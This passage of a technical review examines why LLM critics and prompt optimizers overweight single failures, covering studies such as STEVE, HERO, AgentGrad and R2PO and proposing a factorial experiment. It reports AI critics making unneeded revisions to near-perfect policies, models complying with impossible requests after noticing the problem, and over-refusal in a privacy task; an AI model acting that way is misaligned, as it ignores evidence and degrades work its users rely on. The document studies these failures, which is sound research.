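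The advantage of small batches may come partly from more attempts. Each run went through the training examples twice, so reading everything at once produced two new prompts, while 350 examples in batches of ten produced 70. The researchers then chose a prompt by its accuracy on separate validation questions. The best of 70 prompts of varying quality can easily beat the better of two, even if a typical small-batch prompt is worse. This doesn't explain the decline beyond 50 examples, because all of those runs produced two prompts. Ding and colleagues attribute the decline to the model struggling to extract useful feedback from very long inputs.

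Accuracy was also unstable with small batches. With five examples per batch, the prompt after 56 rounds scored more than 20 percentage points higher on validation questions than the prompt after 24 rounds of the same run. An unrepresentative failure could cause a swing like this, but so could an unlucky rewrite of the prompt based on sensible feedback. Linking the drops in accuracy to salience would require checking which failures came just before them and what the critic wrote about each failure.

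To reduce the instability, Ding and colleagues borrow momentum from numerical training, where it carries part of earlier updates forward. Their optimizer builds on a randomly chosen earlier prompt, favouring those with high validation scores, instead of always continuing from the latest one. The better of its two versions averaged 74.6 per cent across six benchmarks. TextGrad averaged 73.0 when it always continued from the latest prompt and 72.4 when it reverted to the best one so far. The reported gain of 2.2 points is measured against the weaker TextGrad version. Reverting averaged lower only because of one question-classification benchmark, so these results are weak evidence against keep-best selection.

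### Pooling critiques and grouping failures

An optimizer can also ask for several critiques of the same failures and have a model summarize them. Davari and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo on five tasks. They also tested notes on which parts of the prompt had led to correct answers and should stay. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations across five runs:

| | One critique of failures | Six critiques, summarized | One critique, plus notes on successes | Both additions |
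|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging causes | 58.6 ± 4.0 | 60.8 ± 2.4 | 63.6 ± 2.6 | 64.4 ± 2.2 |
| Naming shapes | 52.1 ± 4.9 | 57.8 ± 3.2 | 61.6 ± 4.2 | 63.3 ± 1.2 |
| Penguin tables | 65.1 ± 5.0 | 66.1 ± 2.4 | 66.9 ± 4.0 | 68.6 ± 1.9 |
| Comparing biomedical sentences | 62.5 ± 4.2 | 67.0 ± 2.9 | 68.2 ± 3.0 | 70.4 ± 2.0 |
| Logical entailment | 81.7 ± 3.2 | 84.2 ± 2.0 | 84.2 ± 3.7 | 85.7 ± 3.5 |

Summarizing six critiques raised accuracy by 1 to 6 points and reduced the standard deviation by 30 to 51 per cent. In a separate test that varied the number of critiques, accuracy improved up to about six and declined at eight to ten. The researchers attribute the decline to the summary's limited length, which makes it generic when it has to cover too many critiques. A specific, useful correction can then be lost in general advice, which is the opposite problem to fixation.

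Pooling, like a majority vote over repeated judgments, reduces random variation but not a bias that every critique shares. It also can't correct for an unrepresentative batch, because all six critiques cover the same failures. If a dramatic failure dominates all six, the summary will probably present it as the consensus. The reduced spread is therefore evidence that random variation between critiques caused much of the instability, but not that pooling corrects salience bias.

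AgentGrad groups the failures in a batch by the correction they need. It is designed for systems of language-model agents that pass work to one another. For each failure, it gives a hint to one agent at a time, starting with the last, until the final answer is right. It then compares the original and corrected outputs of the agent whose hint led to the right answer, and writes a critique. Another model sorts the critiques into groups and writes one general correction for each group. In a privacy-protection task, for example, two critiques about revealing names and places went into one group, and a critique about refusing too often went into another.

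The optimizer tries the corrections from the largest groups first. This restores some of the frequency information that random batches lose, since a cause behind $m$ of $F$ failures produces a group of about $m$ critiques. A single failure can still lead to an edit, because the recommended minimum group size cycles from five to three to one. But the optimizer adopts an edit only if it improves accuracy on both its own group and a separate validation set.

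Chu and colleagues tested critique grouping with GPT-5-mini on two tasks, running each version three times. Adding grouping to an optimizer that already identified which agent to correct raised accuracy from 69.3 to 71.9 per cent on questions that require several documents, and from 89.6 to 93.1 per cent on the privacy task. The grouping step also rewrites the critiques in more general terms, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from sorting them.

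In the full system, which grouped critiques by cause, 72 per cent of proposed edits improved results on their own group, and 27 per cent of those went on to improve the validation score. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the program still rejected about four out of five proposals.

For comparison, Chu and colleagues also tested GEPA, an optimizer that, like R2PO, has a model read traces of earlier runs and propose revisions. Only 28 per cent of GEPA's edits improved results on the examples that prompted them. That figure doesn't measure whether GEPA fixates on one trace, which researchers could test by removing the traces from a batch one at a time and seeing which proposed rules disappear.

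### Learning from failures and successes

If failures attract too much attention, it might seem better to learn from correct answers as well. The STEVE experiments suggest that this can make prompts worse. Xu and colleagues compared different sources of feedback, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer the questions. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| | School maths | Yes/no questions | Counting objects |
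|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Feedback from correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Feedback from all answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Feedback from failures only | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Failures only, with a check for new errors | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

The paper reports identical results for feedback from all answers and for ordinary TextGrad, so the all-answers version probably had no check for new errors. Learning only from failures scored 1.4 to 5.1 points higher than that version. The smaller gains amount to one or two questions in a test of 100. Some of the figures also don't fit the described method, because an average of three runs on 100 questions has to end in .0, .3 or .7 after rounding.

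In a single demonstration, one update based on a failure raised accuracy from 74.1 to 88.9 per cent, while one based on a correct answer lowered it to 38.5. The critic's instructions may explain the difference, because they require it to say how to improve the prompt and to be "very creative, critical, and intelligent", even if the answer needs no correction. The ThreeTraj critic was in a similar position, since it had to revise policies that were already nearly perfect.

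With repeated feedback from failures, accuracy in the same demonstration peaked at 88.9 per cent and then fell to 73.2 per cent after 12 rounds, slightly below where it started, as the prompt grew to more than 1,000 tokens. The failures-only version in the table did much better, perhaps because the program used held-out questions to choose the best prompt from the whole run.

STEVE's check for new errors compares fixes with damage. In each round, it tests three candidate prompts on four failures and on 20 questions from a pool that the starting prompt answered correctly. Let $I$ be the share of failures that an edit fixes and $R$ the share of correct answers that it breaks. STEVE accepts the edit if $I > \lambda R$, where the penalty $\lambda$ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 each round. If the current accuracy is $a$, the edit's effect on overall accuracy is

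$$\Delta = (1-a)I - aR,$$

so it helps only if $I > \frac{a}{1-a}R$. Penalties of 1.5 to 2.6, the range over 12 rounds, are right for prompts that are 60 to 72 per cent accurate. A prompt that is 90 per cent accurate needs a penalty of 9.

Suppose an edit to such a prompt fixes one of the four failures and breaks two of the 20 correct answers. STEVE would accept it in the first round, because 0.25 is more than 1.5 × 0.10. If the same rates held for all questions, the edit would gain 2.5 points from the fixes and lose 9 from the new errors. The check therefore overweights failures, whether or not any of them is conspicuous. But a stricter penalty isn't always better. When Xu and colleagues raised it by 1 per round instead of 0.1, accuracy on the counting task fell from 95.7 to 88.3 per cent. With only 20 questions, one chance error can block a good edit.

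The optimizer in *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) revises prompts that generate computer code, and it gives fixes and new errors equal weight when deciding whether to accept a revision. Its critic reads successful and failed programs, with the results of running them, and identifies what to change in the prompt and what to preserve. The optimizer then tests the revised prompt on a separate set of tasks. It counts each newly solved task as +1 and each newly failed one as −1, and accepts the revision only if the average exceeds a minimum.

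Lu and colleagues measured the ratio of fixes to new errors among accepted revisions. It averaged 2.23 when the critic received both successes and failures, and 1.91 when it received only failures. New errors therefore made up about 31% of changed outcomes in the first case and 34% in the second. This supports giving the critic successes as well as failures, but the difference is modest.

These results are compatible with STEVE's because HERO and Davari and colleagues' method use successes to decide what to keep, while the unsuccessful versions in the STEVE experiments drew criticisms from them. STEVE itself uses earlier successes in its check. The practical lesson is to write new rules in response to failures and use successes to limit them.

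Davari and colleagues also found that feedback from failures can erase useful instructions. They took prompts optimized for GPT-3.5 Turbo and continued optimizing them for GPT-4o. On the penguin task, feedback from failures alone lowered accuracy from 95.8 to 92.3 per cent, but adding notes on successes raised it to 96.7. On the shapes task, however, feedback from failures alone raised accuracy from 58.2 to 75.1 per cent. The drop on the penguin task resembles the damage that R2PO's critics did to nearly perfect policies.

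### Evidence that individual failures matter little

Melcer and colleagues question whether optimizers learn much from particular examples. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to optimize prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations. In each run, the optimizer read ten batches of three questions. In some runs, the researchers gave it wrong answers labeled as correct. If the feedback worked like a gradient, this should have made the prompt worse, but they found no significant loss of accuracy on any task.

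Asking the model to improve the prompt significantly raised accuracy on the science and arithmetic tasks, even without showing it any questions or answers. Feedback from actual answers worked better than this on arithmetic, and also on logic puzzles when the optimizer adopted every revision without testing it. Melcer and colleagues think optimizers mainly learn general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers within the length limit, and rarely learn a lesson from a single question.

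This is evidence against the idea that one failure often dominates a prompt. Wrong answers in every batch did no detectable harm, so one unrepresentative answer should usually do even less. However, the main tests had about a 79 per cent chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The versions that tested each revision before adopting it, with only five runs each, had a 12 per cent chance of detecting the same large effect.

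The rule about projects and the missing penguin show that details of individual examples sometimes get into prompts. How much harm these details do may depend on the age of the models, since the largest losses in the STEVE paper involved GPT-3.5 Turbo. Xu and colleagues later repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4 mini answering the questions and GPT-5.4 rewriting the prompts. STEVE beat TextGrad by 8 and 10 points on two difficult reasoning tasks, but by only 0.1 points on 1,009 maths questions (about one question) and 0.5 points on 800 coding problems (about four problems).

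### When a correct warning leads to a worse result

In an agent review loop, a critic intervenes in the current task rather than rewriting a prompt for later ones. It has to choose which runs to interrupt and then repair them, and a critic that chooses well may still fail to repair them.

The AgentGrad experiments show how difficult repair can be, even without false alarms. Chu and colleagues took 244 runs known to have failed and gave the agents hints based on the correct answers or on the requirements for the final output. Helping one agent at a time fixed 186 of the failures, or 76 per cent, and helping all the agents at once fixed only four more. On a fact-checking task, giving hints to one agent at a time fixed 39 of 66 failures. A critic in normal use has no answer key and would presumably fix fewer.

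Suppose a fraction $s$ of runs would succeed without a review. The critic flags a fraction $h$ of the runs that would fail and a fraction $f$ of those that would succeed. Intervening rescues a fraction $r$ of the flagged failures and ruins a fraction $d$ of the flagged successes. The success rate then changes by

$$(1-s)\,h\,r - s\,f\,d.$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs. The critic correctly predicts 90 per cent of the successes and 90 per cent of the failures, so it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 90 of the 900 successes. If interventions rescue a fifth of the flagged failures and ruin half of the flagged successes, they save 18 runs and lose 45. The success rate falls from 90 to 87.3 per cent, even though the critic is usually right. With the same critic and an agent that succeeds only half the time, the interventions would save 90 runs and lose 25.

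Even a warning that correctly identifies a mistake can do harm. For example, an agent may search the wrong folder, notice that the file is missing and look elsewhere. A critic that interrupts after the first search is right about the mistake, but the agent would have corrected it without help. If the agent then restarts or uses its remaining steps to answer the criticism, it may fail. A correct warning can also harm later runs if the system stores it as a general rule. A rule to always search a certain folder first might fix one task but slow down many others.

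Lu and colleagues' tests of three review methods fit this account. Each method started from HERO's optimized prompt, and the figures show the percentage of tasks solved:

| | No review | HERO's review | ReAct | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries in SQL | 63.6 | 64.8 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| General Python tasks | 52.6 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 51.7 |
| Data-science tasks in Python | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 54.7 |
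| Graph-database queries | 85.5 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 81.8 |

ReAct alternates between reasoning and actions such as running code. Dynamic Cheatsheet stores the model's own advice from earlier tasks and reuses it on later ones. It lowered the average on all four benchmarks, though only slightly on data science. When Lu and colleagues used it with the original prompt instead, it raised two averages and lowered two, so the harm isn't universal. (One of the two gains is uncertain, because the paper gives exactly the same average and standard deviation for a different method.)

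HERO's review corrects only the current program. It runs each revised version, rejects any that fail the available checks, and has the model judge whether the evidence supports the change. If the evidence doesn't support it, HERO keeps the earlier program. This method improved all four averages by 1.2 to 4.4 points.

The averages don't show whether the less successful methods interfered with good programs or made poor repairs to bad ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that Dynamic Cheatsheet's stored advice could be the cause, since a misleading lesson from one task can affect the next, but they don't trace any later error to a stored lesson. A developer could distinguish unnecessary interventions from poor repairs by finishing every flagged run twice, once with the intervention and once without.

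## Why one output might outweigh the rest

There are at least five plausible explanations for why one output might outweigh the rest, and more than one could be true. The cause matters because a critic that overreacts to a failed run because of where the run appears in the prompt needs a different remedy from one that edits only because its instructions require an edit.

### Position in the prompt

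Part of the effect may come from the design of transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. A *causal mask* limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens.

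Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, showed how this mask favours early tokens. Suppose a prompt consists of three outputs, each one token long, and every token gives equal weight to all the tokens it can draw on. After one layer, the last token is an equal mixture of the three outputs. The middle token is half the first output and half itself, and the first token is unchanged. In the second layer, the last token averages these three mixtures, so the first output's share is

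$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\right)\approx 61\%.$$

With attention alone, they proved, the first token's share approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows, regardless of content.

Real transformers also have *residual connections*, which carry each token's existing content forward and add the result of attention to it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe layer $t$ as the mixture

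$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where $A^{(t)}$ contains the attention weights, $I$ leaves every token as it was, and $\lambda_t$ is the relative strength of attention, between 0 and 1. Smaller values of $\lambda_t$ favour recent tokens. In the three-output example, setting $\lambda_t$ to one half is enough to put the middle output last:

| Share of the last token's content | First output | Middle output | Last output |
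|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Position encodings, which give the network information about word order, often favour recent tokens as well. Suppose attention falls by a factor of $e^{-m}$ for each token of distance, and the network has no residual connections. By Wu, Wang and colleagues' formula, the most influential position after $t$ layers is then about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. For 30 layers, that is about 3,000 tokens if $m$ is 0.01 and about 285 if $m$ is 0.1. Adding layers moves this position towards the start of the prompt.

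Together, these forces often produce a U-shape, with more influence at both ends of the prompt than in the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with the measured influence of each token in 30 combinations of model and text collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory that included only attention.

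The contribution of training is less clear. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the U-shape for untrained networks without position encoding. But when Wu, Wang and colleagues trained small networks to retrieve a label from a list, accuracy dipped in the middle only if the training examples had favoured the first and last positions. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the first concerns influence before training and the second concerns accuracy after it.

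It is uncertain whether this theory explains biased reviews. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and task performance to future work. Their U-shape also covers the whole prompt, and a critic's prompt usually begins and ends with instructions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that the earliest tokens often receive very high attention even when they are irrelevant, but in a critic's prompt these are probably the start of the instructions, not the first rollout. In the full R2PO prompt, the evidence from the rollouts comes between the task description and a list of earlier attempts, so none of it is near either end.

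Attention weights also don't reliably predict a model's choices. When Lin and colleagues gave two models 80 passages to choose from, Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more to later passages, but both chose early passages too often. Architecture alone can't easily explain why GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, since the network was the same in both cases.

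Position could still account for some of the apparent fixation in ThreeTraj. The main text of the R2PO paper lists the three rollouts as best, worst and median, but its examples list them as worst, median and best, so the order in the prompt is unknown. If the program always used the same order, a critic that overweighted one position would always overweight the same kind of rollout. In CartPole, length would probably work against the fixation, because the worst run has the shortest trace and would take up the least space if the prompt included every step.

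If position is the cause, shuffling the rollouts should shift the critic's attention to whichever one lands in the favoured position, even if that rollout succeeded.

### The instruction to revise

The ThreeTraj critic always had to revise the controller, even when it was nearly perfect, and a rollout labelled "worst" supplied a reason for the change. On this explanation, the critic may correctly identify the failure as rare and still edit the controller because the prompt requires a revision.

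The best support comes from AlwaysCritic, which also had to revise every policy but saw only one rollout, with no label marking it as a failure. Abu Hara and colleagues found that its most common type of error was an unnecessary change to a near-optimal policy, with the critic "citing risks that have not manifested". This happened in 14.2 per cent of its decisions on CartPole and 12.6 per cent on Pong. RepTraj's critic, which also had to revise every policy, made harmful revisions nearly as often as ThreeTraj's.

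Prompt wording can add to the pressure on a critic to make changes. In full R2PO, the critic's prompt includes a target reward and an instruction to change the parameters "most responsible for instability or underperformance", which implies that there is a problem. One of the critic's replies also mentions a rule against reusing earlier settings, which appears in the published prompt for the model that proposes policies but not in the critic's. A critic that applies this rule to its own output can't return a policy unchanged.

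The "worst" label and the requirement to revise could have separate effects. If the requirement causes the harm, letting the critic leave a policy unchanged should prevent most harmful revisions, even if the prompt still labels one rollout "worst". Full R2PO doesn't test this in isolation, because it also changed the evidence. If the label matters, calling the rollouts A, B and C should make the critic discuss the failed one less. The critic might still make equally harmful revisions and give a different reason for them.

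### Training to find faults

A critic might also look for faults because its training rewarded finding them. Suppose a developer gives a model $g$ points for reporting a real fault, deducts $c$ points for a false alarm, and gives nothing for silence. If the model puts the probability of a real fault at $p$, reporting one pays on average when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{g+c}.$$

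If the penalty for a false alarm equals the reward for a correct report, the model should report a fault when the fault is more likely than not to be real. If the penalty is a tenth of the reward, the threshold drops to 9 per cent. If there is no penalty, the best strategy is to report a fault every time, and a model trained this way could learn to criticise nearly perfect work.

Unlike pressure from a particular instruction, this habit should persist when the model is told that no change is needed. The R2PO experiments can't test this because every call used the same model. The STEVE demonstration, in which feedback on a correct answer ruined a prompt, can't test it either, because the critic's instructions required an improvement.

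In Chen and colleagues' study of scientific claims, the judges missed most of the planted overstatements, which is some evidence against a general bias toward finding faults. But those judges only had to give a verdict, and a model might behave differently when asked for a critique.

To test this explanation directly, one could train two copies of a model to critique outputs, penalizing false alarms more heavily in one, and then show both the same rollouts. If the explanation is right, the copy with the lower penalty should revise more of the good policies and report more faults in batches where every run succeeded.

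### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Some models recognise that a cue is misleading and follow it anyway. The car-wash study by Wu, Xue and colleagues included 1,145 requests to do something impossible, such as carry water in a slotted spoon or light a lighter 50 metres underwater. The requests also contained distracting numbers and practical details. The correct response was to point out the problem and not provide a plan.

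The researchers report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2 per cent of the time after recognising the trap. This percentage is misleading because it leaves out every response that recognised the trap and refused. It covers only responses that noticed the problem and complied, and those that noticed it only after they had started working with the numbers. The last column below uses the published rates to include the refusals:

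| | Noticed and refused | Noticed and complied | Complied, refusals left out | Complied, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 68.2% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 48.0% | 28% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 81.8% | 56% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 86.2% | 56% |

On these deliberately difficult requests, the gap between noticing and acting is still large for some models, though much smaller for Claude Opus 4.7.

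In a follow-up, the researchers took cases in which four of the models had identified the problem but complied anyway, and asked again in different ways. More than 90 per cent of each model's responses were correct when the prompt revealed the trap or asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. The researchers conclude that the task had suppressed knowledge the models already had. But the high success rates aren't surprising, because the models had already identified the trap in these cases and one of the new prompts revealed it.

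Wu, Xue and colleagues' test of preventive instructions is more useful for developers. Asking a model to check first whether the task was feasible helped both models they tested avoid substantially more traps. Requiring the models to state a verdict on feasibility before answering helped less. The researchers suggest that models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and didn't use it in the reasoning that followed.

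The same problem may have affected the critic that called a Pong failure "rare" and then rebuilt the controller, and the judges in Jeong and colleagues' experiments that accurately described an answer's weakness and then chose that answer. But the people in the commonsense test had asked for a plan, and the Pong critic's instructions required a revision, so both models may have been following their prompts.

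A critic might describe a failure as rare but still edit the policy heavily in response. This gap between noticing and acting is a separate explanation only if it remains when the critic is free to make no change. If it does, telling the critic how often the failure occurred should improve its estimate of the failure rate but not its edit.

### A human-like availability heuristic

If a critic were subject to something like the availability heuristic described by Tversky and Kahneman, it would overestimate how common a dramatic failure is and make an edit suited to that inflated rate. The mechanism couldn't be quite the same as in people, who recall examples from memory, because a critic has its examples in the prompt. Vivid details might instead have a disproportionate effect on its estimate. An inflated estimate alone wouldn't establish this, since models also miscount items when none stands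 out.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, looked for availability and five other human biases in seven models. Each model read short management scenarios with and without a detail designed to trigger a bias, and chose an answer from a numbered scale. The bias score was

$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average choices with and without the detail, $n$ is the number of options, and $k$ is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people.

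The average score for availability was −0.035, and Kraishan classified the bias as absent because the result was not statistically reliable and its direction varied between models. Only five scenarios tested availability, but their results were fairly similar. A 95 per cent interval calculated from the published figures runs from about −0.09 to 0.02, so a large human-like effect is unlikely in scenarios of this kind.

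By contrast, irrelevant numbers pulled the models' estimates towards them, with an average score of 0.163, a shift of about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale. The framing effect was the reverse of the usual human pattern, with a score of −0.336. A bias well established in people may therefore be absent or reversed in a model.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any of the four models for which Kraishan varied the reasoning limit, but the limit often didn't control how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within its limits, and it averaged just 620 tokens at the highest limit of 8,192. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of much longer reasoning.

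These scenarios are also very different from reviewing rollouts, because the models chose one option in a management problem and didn't have to read traces, compare repeated runs of a policy or revise anything. The result weakens the case for assuming that language models share the human heuristic, but a critic could still overestimate how often a dramatic failure occurs.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

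A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several changes, could compare these explanations using one fixed batch of rollouts. A suitable batch would come from the CartPole controller with 19 perfect runs and one that scored 303. The critic would always see the failed run and the same two perfect ones, while the researcher varied four parts of the prompt:

1. **Labels:** "worst", "median" and "best", or "A", "B" and "C".
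2. **Order:** the failed run first, second or third.
3. **Failure frequency:** not stated, one in 20, or eight in 20.
4. **Permission:** the critic must revise the controller, or may leave it unchanged.

The eight-in-20 figure would be false, but it would show whether the critic uses the failure rate at all, since a more common failure justifies more risk. With eight failures in 20, the median run would still be perfect, so the labels would still make sense.

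These choices give 36 combinations. With 50 replies to each, the experiment would need 1,800 model calls, fewer than the 2,000 in ten runs of R2PO. The researcher would measure the size of each edit and test the new controller in several hundred games, because results from 20 games would be too noisy. The researcher should ask the critic to estimate the failure rate in a separate call with the same evidence, since asking in the same reply could change the edit.

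Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| Explanation | Neutral labels | Moving the failed run | Stating that one run in 20 failed | Allowing no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Little effect | Edits respond to the run in the favoured place | Little effect | Little effect on which run dominates |
| Requirement to revise | Little effect on harm | Little effect | Little effect | Far fewer edits |
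| The label "worst" | Less focus on the failed run | Little effect | Little effect | Some focus on the failed run remains |
| Training to find faults | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | The critic still finds faults and edits |
| Noticing without acting | Little effect | Little effect | More accurate estimate, similar edit | The critic still edits |
| Availability | Little effect | Little effect | Lower estimate and smaller edit | Edits shrink mainly when the frequency is stated |

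The table doesn't separate training to find faults well from a gap between noticing and acting. Replacing the failed run with a third perfect one would help distinguish them. A critic trained to find faults should still invent one, even when allowed to make no change, while a critic that fails to act on what it notices would have no failure to react to.

The second comparison is with availability, but a critic that simply treated the three runs as representative would also overestimate the failure rate and correct its estimate when told how often the failure occurs. Presenting the same failure in dramatic and dull versions would isolate the effect of vividness.

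The researcher should also include a comparison with random edits, which the R2PO experiments lacked, to check whether the controller is simply easy to break.

The factorial design would also reveal combined effects. For example, the label "worst" might matter only when the critic has to revise, because that is when it needs a reason. Detecting such a combination takes more data than detecting the effect of the label alone. With 1,800 replies, the experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 7-point difference in the rate of harmful revisions between the two kinds of label. To be as detectable, a difference in the label's effect between critics that must revise and critics that need not would have to be about 13 points. The results would apply only to one model and one batch of rollouts until researchers repeated the test with others.
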